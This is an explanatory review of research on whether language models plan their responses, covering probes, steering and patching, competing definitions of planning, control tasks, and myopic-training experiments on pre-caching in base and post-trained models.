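# Probing evidence of response planning in base and fine-tuned language models

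## Pretraining, post-training and probes

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Research on response planning asks how much information about its answer the network holds after reading a question but before writing anything. This might include the answer's length, the number of steps in a solution, or the last word of a line of verse. Researchers train small predictors, called probes, to predict such properties from the numbers the network computes as it reads. They do this with base models, which are trained only to continue existing text, and with post-trained models, which are trained further as assistants. If only post-trained models hold this information, it probably comes from the later training, but if base models hold it too, then learning to predict text was enough to produce it.

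In *Lecture 1* of a course on post-training, Lambert gives two related models the unfinished sentence "The president of the United States in 2006 was". Meta's Llama 3.1 405B Base answers George W. Bush, then goes on to name the governor of Florida in the same year and a senator from Arizona. The Allen Institute for AI made the second model, Tülu 3 405B, by post-training the Llama model. Tülu answers in a full sentence, adds the dates of Bush's two terms and stops.

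Both texts begin with the same name, so the opening barely distinguishes them. Suppose an observer tries to predict each text's length from the network's internal state at the end of the prompt. Tülu's answer is two sentences long, which gives the observer something definite to look for. The base model's text is a list that could continue through every officeholder in the country, and its length may not depend on anything in that state.

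*The Alignment Tax* (2026) measured a related difference in another pair of models, the base and instruct versions of Qwen3-14B. The researchers sampled ten answers from each model to each of 200 questions, then grouped answers that shared enough word pairs. The base model's ten answers fell into 9.26 groups on average, and the instruct model's into 3.58. Grouping by shared wording can count a paraphrase as a new answer, so the base figure probably overstates how much the answers differ in substance. Still, the prompt determines much less of what the base model will write. This variation limits the score that any predictor given only the prompt could reach. That limit, called the prediction ceiling, can differ between two versions of one model.

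### Next-token prediction and activations

In pretraining, the network receives a text and, at every position, assigns a probability to each possible next token given the tokens so far. The loss at each position is the negative logarithm of the probability assigned to the actual next token, and training adjusts the weights to lower the sum of these losses. To generate text, a program picks a token from the predicted distribution, appends it to the text and runs the network again.

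Each token enters the network as a vector, a list of typically thousands of numbers. The vector passes through a stack of layers. In each layer, an operation called attention brings in information from the vectors at earlier positions, a further computation processes the result, and the layer adds its output to the running vector (the residual stream). The vector at a given layer and position is called an activation, or hidden state. After the last layer, a final step turns the vector into next-token probabilities.

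Each token in these models can attend only to itself and earlier tokens. The activation at the last token of a prompt therefore depends only on the prompt, and any information it contains about the answer is present before the model generates any of the answer.

### The stages after pretraining

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* divides training into pretraining, which produces the base model from billions or trillions of examples, and post-training, which refines that model. Post-training usually has several stages.

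Supervised instruction tuning, also called supervised fine-tuning (SFT), trains a model on prompts paired with good answers. It uses the same next-token loss as pretraining, applied to the tokens of the answer. Preference training uses pairs of responses to the same prompt, in which a person or another model has picked the better response. A popular method, direct preference optimization (DPO), uses a fixed set of these pairs and raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one.

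In reinforcement learning, the model generates responses, a scorer rates them, and the update makes high-scoring responses more probable. The method is called reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) when the scorer is a second network trained on human preferences, and reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) when the scorer is a check, such as comparing a mathematical answer with the known solution. Developers commonly add a penalty to keep the model close to a reference model, so training maximizes the expected reward minus a multiple of the divergence between the two. Lambert stresses that the reward in RLHF applies to the whole response, not to individual tokens.

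### Why training might produce lookahead

A reward for the whole response makes early tokens answerable for late ones. Blondel, Sander and colleagues (2025), in *Autoregressive Language Models are Secretly Energy-Based Models*, work out what this requires. With reward R(x, y) for response y to prompt x, and the drift penalty at weight one, the ideal model gives each response a probability proportional to

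p_ref(y | x) × exp(R(x, y)),

where p_ref is the reference model's probability. The formula covers whole responses. A model that writes token by token has to translate it into a choice at each step.

In a made-up example, the reference model opens its answer with token A or token B, each with probability ½. After A, half of the continuations (by probability) receive a reward of ln 3 and the rest receive zero. After B, all receive zero. The exponential triples the weight of every rewarded answer, so answers that open with A have a total weight of ½ × (½ × 3 + ½ × 1) = 1, and answers that open with B have ½. The ideal model therefore opens with A with probability ⅔. Token A receives no reward itself, but its probability rises because some of its continuations are rewarded.

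In general, Blondel and colleagues show, the score of a candidate token must be

q(s, a) = r(s, a) + V(s followed by a).

Here, s is the text so far, a is the candidate token, and r is the token's immediate reward, which in this setting includes the log-probability that the reference model gave it. V is the logarithm of the summed exponentials of the scores of all possible next tokens. Each of those scores contains its own V, and so on to the end of the response, so if a model's scores are right, its choice of token reflects the value of every possible continuation.

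Pretraining leads to the same result in a different way. The probability of a whole text is the product of its next-token probabilities, so a network that predicted every next token perfectly would reproduce the distribution of whole texts, and its scores would already contain V. For example, when a text has reached "There are" and is about to list some reasons, the correct probability of "three" is the total probability of all continuations that begin with that word. Most of those continuations give three reasons, so predicting "three" accurately requires some estimate of what the list will contain.

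The proof assumes a perfect fit, but a real network has to approximate V with a fixed number of layers, and computing V exactly takes a number of operations that grows exponentially with the length of the response. In *The Pitfalls of Next-Token Prediction*, Bachmann and Nagarajan (2024) built a minimal task that requires lookahead and found that next-token training failed on it for two architectures, although the task is easy to learn by other means. Blondel and colleagues reply that the objective is sound and that the difficulty is in reaching its minimum. The two results are compatible because the theorem describes the best possible predictor, while the experiment tested the predictors that training actually produced. Measurement is needed to determine how close a particular language model comes to the ideal.

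Next-token training could lead a model to prepare for later tokens. Wu, Morris and Levine (2024), in *Do Language Models Plan Ahead for Future Tokens?*, point out that later positions use earlier activations through attention, so the loss on a later token also adjusts the computation at earlier positions. Training can therefore favour storing information that is useless for predicting the next token but useful afterwards, which they call pre-caching. Under their alternative explanation, breadcrumbs, the features that help predict the next token also happen to help later. Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026), in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors*, add that the network applies the same weights at every position, so a feature that training builds where it is useful can also appear where it is not.

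The stages still differ in where the continuation comes from. Pretraining and instruction tuning use text that already exists, while reinforcement learning has the model generate answers and rewards it based on the completed ones. This is some reason to expect that, after reinforcement learning, activations carry less information about how similar documents tend to continue and more about how the model's own answer will turn out.

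### How a probe works

*Emergent Response Planning in LLM* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) uses a method typical of the field. One task gives the model the first sentence of a children's story and asks for a continuation that introduces an animal. Before the model writes anything, the researchers save the prompt's activations at every layer. The model then writes its continuation, y, and a rule g(y) turns the finished text into a label, in this case the animal. For a study of length, g(y) would count the tokens. Each prompt yields one pair, a saved activation and a label.

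The probe learns to predict the label from the activation. Dong and colleagues train it on 60 percent of the pairs, use 20 percent for validation and report its score on the remaining 20 percent. The language model's weights stay fixed. Their probe is a network with a single hidden layer of between 1 and 1,024 units, and they search for the best combination of hidden-layer size and language model layer. They also require that the label cannot be inferred from the first token of the response, since otherwise next-token prediction alone could explain the probe's success.

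Several choices in this method affect what a good score means. A powerful probe may compute the attribute itself from other information in the activation. Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026), in *How Much is Left?*, a study of response length, guard against this with a purely linear probe, which can only take a weighted sum of its inputs. The wording of the prompt can also reveal the label, as when a question asks for a one-word reply and the label is the reply's length. An attribute therefore counts as decodable only if a probe beats a baseline that the researchers have stated.

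How the model chooses tokens also affects how well a probe can predict its answers. Dong and colleagues always take the most probable token, so each prompt has one answer and one label. Merzouk and colleagues sample tokens from the model's distribution, so the same prompt can produce answers of different lengths, and a probe of the prompt can't determine which will occur. Taking the most probable token removes this limit in principle, but a label may still depend on a near tie between two tokens late in the answer, which a probe at the end of the prompt will have trouble predicting.

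Three measures recur:

- Correlation runs from −1 to 1 and measures how closely predictions rise and fall with the true values. The Spearman and Kendall versions compare only the ordering, and the Pearson version measures fit to a straight line.
- F1 is for labels that fall into classes. It combines the share of a class's predictions that are right with the share of its true cases that the probe finds, and runs from 0 to 1.
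- Mean absolute error is the average distance between prediction and truth, in the units of the attribute.

A probe that always predicts exactly twice the true length has a perfect correlation with the true length but a large error. Merzouk and colleagues illustrate the error with a four-token answer, where the true numbers of remaining tokens are 4, 3, 2 and 1. A probe that predicts 6, 3, 4 and 1 is off by 2, 0, 2 and 0, so its average error is 1.0 token. Whether an error is small depends on how much lengths vary in the data, so they compare it with the error from always guessing the median. F1 scores also need a baseline. In the tests that Dong and colleagues ran, the classes are equally common, so random guessing scores about 0.25 with four animals to choose from and about 0.5 with two classes.

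### Steering and patching

A probe shows that information is present in an activation, but the rest of the network may never use that information. Whether it counts as a plan depends on the definition. Most definitions require some evidence of cause and effect, which can only be obtained through an intervention.

Steering adds a chosen vector to the activations while the model writes. Merzouk and colleagues took the direction their linear probe uses to predict the remaining length and added it at one layer of Llama-3.1-8B as the model solved school mathematics problems. Across the range of strengths they chose, the average solution length went from 155 to 283 tokens, compared with 227 without steering. The direction can therefore control length, but they acknowledge that this does not establish that the model uses it when there is no steering. They also did not test whether a random direction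 would have a similar effect.

Activation patching uses activations that the model itself produced. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) describes a current version. The model first answers a question with step-by-step reasoning, and the researchers save its activation at each reasoning token. They then give it the same question with an instruction to state only the answer, and replace the activation at the last position of this prompt with a saved one. If the model answers correctly with the replacement but not without it, the saved activation carried information the model could use.

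### Three possible effects of post-training

If post-training creates lookahead, probes on base models should do no better than their baselines, and steering or patching the supposed plan in a base model should not affect its later output.

Post-training may instead strengthen lookahead that pretraining had already produced. If so, an attribute should be decodable both before and after post-training, with better probe scores or larger causal effects after it. *Large Language Model Post-Training* (2026), a survey, makes this somewhat plausible because it describes preference training as reweighting behaviour the model can already produce, though it discusses behaviour rather than activations.

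The remaining possibility is that post-training changes which upcoming text the activations carry information about. The base model in Lambert's example was continuing a run of names and offices, not writing an answer, so its activations may have held a good deal of information about that continuation and very little about answer length. A probe for answer length would then score badly on the base model and well on its post-trained version, as if post-training had created lookahead. To tell these cases apart, researchers have to determine what the base model was about to write. The effect may also differ between attributes.

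### Base against instruct, and before against after reinforcement learning

Most studies compare a base model with the "instruct" or "chat" model released alongside it, so the comparison covers everything developers did in between. *Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) documents the full development of one open family of models. Its developers trained the base model further with supervised fine-tuning, then DPO, then reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. They had already included instruction data and written-out reasoning late in base training to prepare for these stages.

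Some post-trained models have had no reinforcement learning. *Answering in the User's Variety* (2026) lists the released checkpoints (weights saved after successive training stages) of several model families. In that list, the last stage for Zephyr-7B-β and Tülu 2 is DPO, which trains the model on a fixed set of preference pairs without scoring new answers from the model.

The prompts usually differ too. *Measuring, Localizing, and Reducing the AI-Like Writing Style of Post-Trained LLMs* (2026) notes that base models given chat-style instructions do worse or copy boilerplate, so it gives the base model a document-like prompt and the post-trained model a chat message. Dong and colleagues likewise give their base models worked examples and their post-trained models instructions or the bare question. The base models might not produce a usable answer otherwise, but a gap in probe scores can then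 come from the prompt as well as the weights.

To isolate the effect of reinforcement learning, a study could compare the Olmo 3 checkpoints from just before and just after that stage. It could also compare the base model with Olmo 3 RL-Zero, a set of models that Ettinger and colleagues trained by reinforcement learning directly from the base. The results may differ because the first comparison starts from the DPO checkpoint, which already answers like an assistant, unlike the base model.

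## When information about the future counts as a plan

A comparison of two checkpoints may show that later training makes an attribute easier to decode from the model's activations. Whether the later model also plans more depends on what counts as a plan, and researchers have proposed several definitions. The loosest requires only a successful probe, while the strictest requires an experiment showing that the supposed plan changes the words leading up to its target.

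### The definitions, from weakest to strictest

Dong and colleagues use the weakest criterion: they conclude that a model is planning its response if a probe on the prompt's activations makes "non-trivial" predictions of an attribute. The published version of the paper, *Emergent Response Planning in LLMs* (Dong, Zhou and colleagues, 2025), includes their rule about the first token in the definition. The activation must encode both the next token and the long-term attribute, and the next token must not directly reveal the attribute. On multiple-choice questions, for instance, they told the model to give its analysis before its answer. They leave the question of whether the model uses the information to later work.

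*Where's the Plan?* (Ma and Rui, 2026) distinguishes between information about a future word being present in a model and the model using it. In its rhyming couplet task, the model reads a first line ending in "fright" and should end the second line with a rhyme, such as "night". A given layer and position holds a *planning-compatible representation* if a probe can decode the second line's last word from it "substantially better" than from other positions. It is a *causally active planning site* if replacing its activation with one from a run headed for a different rhyme shifts the output substantially toward that rhyme. Read literally, the second definition could include the position of "fright" itself, even though replacing its activation with that of "fear" may only change which word the model has to rhyme with, as editing the prompt would. A shift at the line break is more informative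 because the model must have carried any rhyme information there from an earlier position.

Other definitions also require the plan to affect the words before its target. *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) defines forward planning as creating representations at earlier positions that encode properties of a later goal token. Backward planning means using those representations to generate the tokens in between. Planning succeeds when the representations causally affect the goal token and the tokens in between make that token more likely.

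The researchers check the effect on likelihood by regenerating text. In one example, the model wrote "And stood for years, enduring every trick" to rhyme with "brick". They delete the first line and the word "trick", then have the model complete what remains. If it supplies a rhyme for "brick" more often than chance, the words before the gap had already made such a rhyme more likely.

Hanna and Ameisen (2026), in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale*, state two conditions. Given a prompt of n tokens, the model must have an internal representation of a token or concept t that

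1. causes it to output t at some position n + k, where k > 1, and
2. causes it to output a context that licenses t.

A context licenses a word if it sets up a place where the word fits. In a sentence that begins "Someone who handles financial records is", the word "accountant" needs "an" before it. A representation of "accountant" would therefore meet both conditions if it caused the model to write "an" and then "accountant". Hanna and Ameisen acknowledge that licensing is hard to quantify, because many words may fit the same context.

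Nainani, Watts and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting and Characterizing Planning in Language Models*, define planning in terms of features. A feature here is a direction in activation space that a separate network, called a sparse autoencoder, has learned to pick out, ideally one for each concept. Suppose the model is about to write token y_n, and token y_m comes later. A feature is a *future-token encoding* for y_m if the model's final output step, applied to the feature's direction alone, ranks y_m among the top K tokens. To test for *precursor influence*, the researchers subtract a multiple of that direction at a position before y_n and let the model write on. The feature has precursor influence if this

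- changes the next token, y_n,
- changes at least one token between y_n and y_m, and
- removes y_m from the output.

The model is planning for y_m if a single feature is a future-token encoding and has precursor influence.

This definition is the strictest about timing, because the feature must already affect the next token. Taken literally, it even excludes "an accountant", because no token lies between the article and the noun. It is less strict about purpose, because changing one token usually changes the tokens after it, so all three effects can occur even if the original words did nothing to prepare for y_m.

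### Four hard cases

Hanna and Ameisen imagine a model that always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 and so on. A probe could predict its output many tokens ahead, even though the task requires no planning. Dong and colleagues' condition excludes this case, because all the later numbers can be worked out from any one number.

A model that counts up in twos from any even number is harder to rule out as a planner. If researchers replace its activation at 4 with one from 10, it should continue 12, 14, 16, so the replacement affects every later number. Yet each number may depend only on the one before it, in which case the replacement affects 16 only through the numbers already printed. The numbers 12 and 14 also make 16 more likely, as successful backward planning requires, but the model has no representation of 16 that helps it produce 12.

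Dong and colleagues describe a model that answers yes/no questions in the language of the prompt, French or English. A probe can tell whether the answer will be *oui/non* or *yes/no* by detecting the language, which is also clear from the first token. Their definition therefore excludes this case, but the causal definitions may not. A representation of French can cause both the final *oui* and the French words before it, and those words are a context in which *oui* fits. Subtracting that representation could also have all three effects that Nainani and colleagues require, though they would set the case aside if *oui* already appeared in the prompt. To exclude the case, a definition has to require a representation of the word *oui* rather than of French in general.

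In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may represent Austin as soon as it reads "Texas". Hanna and Ameisen point out that removing this representation would stop the model from writing "Austin", so it meets their condition on the target. The representation probably does not shape the context, since a model can predict "is" without representing the capital. But Austin counts as planned under Dong and colleagues' definition, because a probe can decode it and "is" gives no hint of it.

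A probe could predict response length well from a problem's difficulty, even if the model works step by step and stops when it is done. Hard mathematics problems usually get longer solutions than easy ones, and the activation at the end of the prompt is likely to reflect the difficulty. The condition on the next token does not rule this out, because solutions to hard and easy problems may open with the same words. The stricter definitions are mostly about words, and no single token stands for an answer of 400 tokens. Length and number of reasoning steps, two of the attributes that Dong and colleagues probe, are therefore hard even to state as plans in those terms.

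The table applies each definition to these cases. Ma and Rui's definition is about rhymes, so the table extends it to other targets. The verdicts on the counting and Texas cases come from Hanna and Ameisen, and the verdict on the language case comes from Dong and colleagues. The other verdicts follow from the wording of the definitions.

| Definition | Always prints 0, 2, 4, 6 | *Oui* or *yes* | Austin, at "Texas" | Hard prompt, long answer |
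|---|---|---|---|---|
| A probe can decode it | Plan | Plan | Plan | Plan |
| Dong and colleagues | No plan | No plan | Plan | Plan |
| Ma and Rui, planning-compatible | No plan: no position stands out | No plan: no position stands out | Doubtful: "is" should be at least as informative | Plan if one position stands out |
| Ma and Rui, causally active | Untestable: no run has a different target | Plan if a swap changes the language | Plan if a swap changes the city | Plan if a swap changes the length |
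| Maar and colleagues | No plan | Possibly a plan: language is a property of the goal word | No plan | Does not apply: no goal word |
| Hanna and Ameisen | No plan | Plan only if French counts as the concept | No plan | No plan, unless the model represents length and writes to fit it |
| Nainani and colleagues | No plan | Plan if a French feature promotes *oui* | No plan | Does not apply: no target token |

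### From a successful probe to a plan

The argument from "a probe predicts the response" to "the model planned it" needs five premises:

1. The probe beats a fair baseline on prompts outside its training set.
2. The activation represents the attribute itself, not just something in the prompt that correlates with it. The hard mathematics problem defeats this premise, because the probe may be reading difficulty.
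3. The information goes beyond what the next token reveals. The counting model and the French answer defeat this premise.
4. The model uses the information to produce the attribute. Information that a probe can decode but the model ignores defeats this premise.
5. The model also uses the information to choose the words on the way. Austin defeats this premise, because "is" would have come next anyway.

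The premise about difficulty is the hardest to make precise. When the model always takes the most probable token, the prompt determines the response, so any information about the response is also information about the prompt. A test for planning must therefore distinguish an attribute the model has already computed from one the probe computes.

Dong and colleagues could reply that they define planning as encoding information about the future response, so they do not need any premises about whether the model uses that information. Their conclusion then follows, but it no longer implies that the model would write anything different without the information.

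### Control tasks and the power of the probe

A probe may learn a task itself, and researchers may then credit the model with the result. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, point out that if an activation preserves everything about the input, a flexible enough probe with enough data can learn any task from it. They measured the problem on ELMo, an early language model, with probes that label each word's part of speech. For comparison, they built a control task that gives every word in the vocabulary a random label from the same set of 45 used for parts of speech. A word keeps its label wherever it appears, so a probe can succeed only by recognising the word and memorising its label. They define *selectivity* as accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task.

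A linear probe scored 97.2 percent on parts of speech and 71.2 percent on a control with random labels, for a selectivity of 26.0. A probe with a hidden layer of 1,000 units scored 97.3 and 92.8, for a selectivity of only 4.5, because it could memorise nearly all of the random labels. Cutting the hidden layer to 10 units lowered accuracy only to 97.2 and raised selectivity to 16.6. Dong and colleagues found that their probes' performance levelled off by 128 hidden units, which makes it less likely that capacity alone explains the probes' scores.

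Selectivity can also reverse a comparison based on accuracy. Linear probes on ELMo's first layer were slightly more accurate than those on its second (97.2 against 96.6 percent) but less selective (26.0 against 31.4). Hewitt and Liang suggest that the first layer makes it easier to identify the word, and so to memorise its label. Similarly, a small gap in probe accuracy between a base model and its post-trained version might reflect how easily a probe can memorise labels from each.

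*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) raises a reasonable objection to the method. It points out that "love" can be a noun or a verb depending on the sentence, but its control label never changes, so the best strategy on the control task is to memorise the labels and guess the most common one for new words. A low control score therefore shows that a probe is bad at memorising words, but doesn't show that it reads grammar from the activation. The method is still standard, and *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review, treats high selectivity as a sign that the activation encodes the property.

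Studies of response planning need a different control because each prompt usually appears only once. No probe could learn random labels that carry over to new prompts, so every probe would look selective. A useful control has to preserve the suspected shortcut. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* trained probes to predict whether patching in a saved reasoning activation would yield the right answer. Activations from early in the reasoning succeeded more often, so a probe could score well by using position alone. The control probes were therefore trained on labels shuffled among activations at the same position.

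All 50 of the main probes beat their controls. The average margin in AUROC, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, was 0.284 for Llama 3.1 8B and 0.263 for Qwen 2.5 7B. For response length, researchers could create a control by shuffling the lengths among prompts of equal difficulty. A probe that still beat this control would be detecting more than difficulty.

### Information the model does not use

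Even a perfectly selective probe does not show whether the model uses the information the probe finds. Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, trained small networks to judge whether one sentence follows from another. In one version of the training data, every main verb was in the past tense, so tense could not help with the task. A probe on the simplest network, which adds up word vectors, still identified tense with 82.2 percent accuracy, compared with 82.4 percent when the training data mixed tenses and 50 percent for guessing.

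Much of this information came from word vectors already trained on other text. In a separate comparison, accuracy fell from 83.7 to 60.1 percent when the network started from random vectors instead. These networks are far simpler than current language models, but information that a probe finds in a post-trained model may likewise be left over from pretraining and play no part in the new behaviour.

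Hanna and Ameisen looked for this gap in Dong and colleagues' story task, in which the model introduces an animal. On Llama-3-8B-Instruct, their probes predicted the animal with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 at every layer but the first, close to the original result. They then paired prompts that led to different animals and copied the last token's activations, at all layers, from one prompt into the other. In every model they patched, the other prompt's animal appeared less than 10 percent of the time, and in most cases the model still introduced the original animal.

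This is good evidence that the last position does not determine the animal by itself. It is weaker evidence against a plan, because the model could still attend to the rest of the original prompt, which may contain the same information. Hanna and Ameisen also observe that the words before the animal are generic. A "small, curious" creature could be a fox or many other animals, so these words do little to set up a particular one.

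Ma and Rui suggest that the line break in a couplet may attend strongly to the rhyme word and so pick up information about it that no later computation uses. They call this passive attention accumulation. It would explain why, in all but one of their models, patching the line break had almost no effect on the rhyme.

### Interventions that create the effect

A probe can find information that the model does not use, and an intervention can affect the model's output by adding information it would not normally contain. Maar and colleagues reason that steering at an early position would change a later rhyme predictably only if that position held a planning representation. But the steering vector might insert a plan where there was none.

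Grant, Han and colleagues (2025), in *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks*, show that an intervention can easily produce an unnatural activation. Suppose a model's natural activations fill a disc of radius r centred on the origin, and include (r, 0) and (0, r). An intervention that combines the first coordinate of (r, 0) with the second coordinate of (0, r) produces (r, r), which lies outside the disc because it is √2 × r from the centre. They also found that three common methods, including patching along the average difference between two groups, shift activations away from natural ones.

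Such a shift is harmless if it has no effect on later layers. They call it *pernicious* if it activates a hidden pathway, because the expected output may then come from a mechanism that the model never uses on ordinary text. A hidden pathway is an objection to the claim that the model plans with a direction, but not to the claim that the direction *can* control the rhyme. Interventions vary widely in strength. Grant and colleagues note that Lindsey and colleagues, who studied Claude 3.5 Haiku, multiplied some feature values by up to 15, while Maar and colleagues add 1.5 times an average difference between natural activations.

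Liu and Chen (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism*, tested this danger by planting hidden pathways in four models, the largest with 7 billion parameters. The pathways were inactive on every benchmark prompt, so the models' answers did not change. Switching the pathways off showed which successful interventions had depended on them. In one task, the model had to choose "he" or "she" after a phrase such as "The king from Paris said that". The interventions that worked through a planted pathway tended to be closer to natural activations than the others, so distance from natural activations did not help identify them. Interventions trained to produce the desired answer were especially likely to rely on a planted pathway. When the pathway was of a more easily detected kind, 81 to 100 percent of these interventions' successes on this task came mainly through it.

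Successful interventions seemed to rely on unnatural activity less often in unmodified models. At most 0.8 percent of those in GPT-2 and Pythia showed signs of it, but the figure was about 30 percent in Qwen2.5-7B for one tightly restricted type of trained intervention on a grammar task. The true rates could be higher because the detector can miss pathways in which each unit stays within its normal range.

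Sometimes the damage is obvious from the text. When Nainani and colleagues subtracted features for the minus sign during a programming task, the model wrote a stray line of code followed by rows of quotation marks. The minus sign disappeared, as precursor influence requires, but the model also failed to write the rest of the program. The researchers label such cases "can't say" and leave them out of their figures.

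Ma and Rui used two controls at the rhyme word, replacing its activation with zeros or with one from an unrelated sentence about the weather. The new rhyme almost never appeared under either control, so disruption alone does not explain the effect of patching there. This result leaves open whether a model normally uses the rhyme information at the line break or responds to it only when researchers insert it. Hanna and Ameisen test this more directly by setting the model's own features to zero, although the resulting activations may also be unnatural.

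## Lookahead in models trained only to predict text

GPT-J-6B, a six-billion-parameter model, was trained only to predict the next token of the Pile, an 825-gigabyte collection of text. Finding lookahead in it would therefore show that lookahead doesn't require reinforcement learning. In *Future Lens*, Pal, Sun and colleagues (2023) measured how well a single activation in GPT-J predicts tokens beyond the next one.

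### Reading later tokens from one activation

Given the prompt "Madison Square Garden is located in", GPT-J continues with "New" and then "York". The activation at "in" must contain the information used to predict "New". To test whether it also contains information about "York", Pal and colleagues trained linear models to predict a later token from the activation at one layer. They also copied the activation into a run of GPT-J on an unrelated prompt and checked whether the model then produced "New York". Copying worked best when the unrelated prompt was a set of ten vectors trained to bring out as much of the original continuation as possible.

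With the trained prompt, the prediction for the token after next matched GPT-J's own choice more than 48 percent of the time, with the best results in the middle layers. A table of common token pairs, compiled from 900,000 documents, matched it 20.1 percent of the time. For names that span several tokens, the trained prompt's predictions were correct 44 percent of the time two tokens ahead, 42 percent three ahead and 37 percent four ahead.

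The 48 percent probably overstates what the activation contains. Pal and colleagues tested only positions where GPT-J had predicted the next token correctly, which favours predictable text. They also gave the model the true tokens in between, so when it predicted "York", its input included "New" as well as the copied activation. The linear readers did not receive these tokens, and in the middle layers they scored about 25 percent, only five points above the table of pairs.

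Accuracy also depended heavily on the probability GPT-J gave its next token. It was 26 percent when that probability was below 30 percent and 95 percent when it was above 90 percent. Many of the later tokens these methods recover therefore come from text that is easy to continue. Even so, a model trained only on next-token prediction does carry some information about later tokens, though how that information gets there remains to be explained.

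### How later tokens shape earlier activations

Wu and colleagues distinguish pre-caching (storing features for later positions) from breadcrumbs (next-token features that happen to help later). Their method starts from the gradient, which determines how training changes each weight.

Imagine that the network had a separate copy of its weights, θ_i, for each position i, and write ℓ_j for the loss at position j. Because of attention, θ_i affects the loss at position i and at every position after it. The gradient for θ_i is therefore

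∇ℓ_i + ∇ℓ_(i+1) + … + ∇ℓ_n.

The first term improves the prediction of the next token. The others change the activation at position i in ways that help later predictions, and they are the only source of pre-caching. Real networks use the same weights at every position, so training sums these gradients across positions.

Wu and colleagues then trained networks without the later terms, a method they call myopic training. Each position still reads the activations before it, but no gradient flows back through them. A myopic network can therefore use information computed at earlier positions, but training does not shape that computation to help later predictions. The difference in final loss between a myopic network and an ordinary one, the *myopia gap*, measures how much pre-caching lowers the loss. If breadcrumbs alone explain the apparent lookahead, the gap should be close to zero.

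### A task that requires preparation

The first experiment used a task in which preparation should help. A two-layer network reads a stream of random numbers. With probability p, the correct output at a position is the sum of sin(10x) over the ten previous numbers x, and otherwise it is the current number. The current output never depends on the sine of the current number, but it is efficient to compute that sine when the number arrives, so that a later position only has to add up ten stored values. Without stored values, a later position must compute all ten sines at once, which is much harder for a single layer.

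When p is small, most of this preparation is wasted. The second column below gives the chance, (1 − p)^10, that none of the next ten positions uses a given sine. The losses are divided by p, and a network that always outputs zero would score 1.26.

| p | Stored value never used | Ordinary training | Myopic training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 90% | 0.096 | 1.10 |
| 0.1 | 35% | 0.016 | 0.97 |
| 0.3 | 3% | 0.0030 | 1.03 |
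| 1.0 | 0% | 0.0074 | 1.26 |

Networks given ordinary training learned the task at every value of p, while those given myopic training did little better than always answering zero. A linear probe also recovered sin(10x) from the ordinary network's first-layer activation at the position where x arrived. The probe could not have computed the sine itself, because x and sin(10x) have almost no linear relationship. Next-token-style training can therefore teach a network to compute values for later positions, even when those values go unused nine times out of ten.

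Multiplication gave a similar result. Wu and colleagues trained networks to multiply numbers of up to five digits, padded with zeros to either five or ten digits. The extra zeros carry no information, but they give the network more positions to compute at. An ordinary network did better with the longer padding and got 99 percent of the hardest problems right. The myopic network's accuracy on the same problems fell from 39 to 5 percent, though Wu and colleagues suggest that longer inputs also made it harder for attention to find the right digits.

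### The myopia gap on ordinary text

The gap was much smaller on natural language. Wu and colleagues trained the 124-million-parameter GPT-2 architecture from scratch on 4.6 million sequences of 64 tokens. The ordinary model reached a loss of 3.28 and the myopic one 3.40. A third model, which had access to only the current token, reached 5.33. Access to the context therefore lowered the ordinary model's loss by 2.05. The myopic model achieved 1.93 of that reduction, or 94 percent, without any training signal to prepare for later tokens.

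They also checked whether the ordinary model was sacrificing next-token accuracy to help later positions. They trained another network to predict only the next token while reading past activations from the trained ordinary model. This network didn't have to prepare information for later positions, but its loss was 3.26, only 0.02 lower than the ordinary model's. At this size, then, breadcrumbs account for most of the model's use of its past activations.

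For larger models, Wu and colleagues used Pythia, a family of open base models, in sizes from 14 million to 2.8 billion parameters. Training these from scratch would have needed more data, so they took finished Pythia models and trained each further, either ordinarily or myopically, on 10 million sequences. From 70 million parameters upward, the gap in loss between the two kinds of training grew with model size, and they conclude that pre-caching is no longer negligible at 2.8 billion. This comparison is harder to interpret than the one with GPT-2. Ordinary pretraining had already given the models whatever pre-caching they had, so part of the gap may come from disrupting it. That part could also grow with model size, because a larger model might have more to disrupt or need longer to adapt.

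The gap does not depend on size alone. Rofin and colleagues trained four-layer models, far smaller than GPT-2, on simple children's stories, and found a loss of 2.53 with ordinary training and 3.29 with myopic training. The gap of 0.76 is about six times the one Wu and colleagues found for GPT-2. The figures are hard to compare directly because the text was different and training lasted only 1,000 steps, but they are evidence against a simple rule that small models gain little from pre-caching.

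### Which features predict later tokens

Rofin and colleagues also looked at where individual features come from. For a feature at a given layer and position, they split each training update into three parts:

- the direct part, which comes through that activation from the loss on the next token,
- the pre-cached part, which comes through it from the loss on later tokens, and
- the shared part, which does not pass through that activation at all but changes the same weights.

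They then measured how far each part moved the feature towards its final form. This requires training the model twice on the same data in the same order, because the final form is unknown until the first run ends.

One of their test cases was a network trained to predict legal moves in the board game Othello. In any position, some pieces could change colour without affecting the legal next moves, but probes can recover their colours from the network. For these pieces, the direct part made no clear contribution (a 95 percent interval of −4.69 to 2.74). The pre-cached part did contribute (0.55 to 3.05), and the shared part probably contributed more (2.93 to 9.91). Information that is useless for the next token can therefore build up in an activation mostly because the same weights are useful elsewhere.

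In the story models, probes identified parts of speech and grammatical roles about equally well after ordinary and myopic training. Pre-caching mattered more for a feature that tracked how far into the original story a token was, and in the middle layers it contributed more to that feature than the direct part did. This feature describes a token's position in existing text rather than where the model will stop, although a sense of how much of a story is left could help predict length.

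Training a large model twice was too expensive, so the researchers tested Gemma 2 2B, a Google model with about two billion parameters, by removing one feature at one token. They then divided the total change in the model's predictions at later positions by the change in its next prediction. A high ratio suggests pre-caching. A feature for the word "An" had a ratio of 0.011, so removing it affected almost only the next prediction. A feature for class and method definitions in code had a ratio above 13,000.

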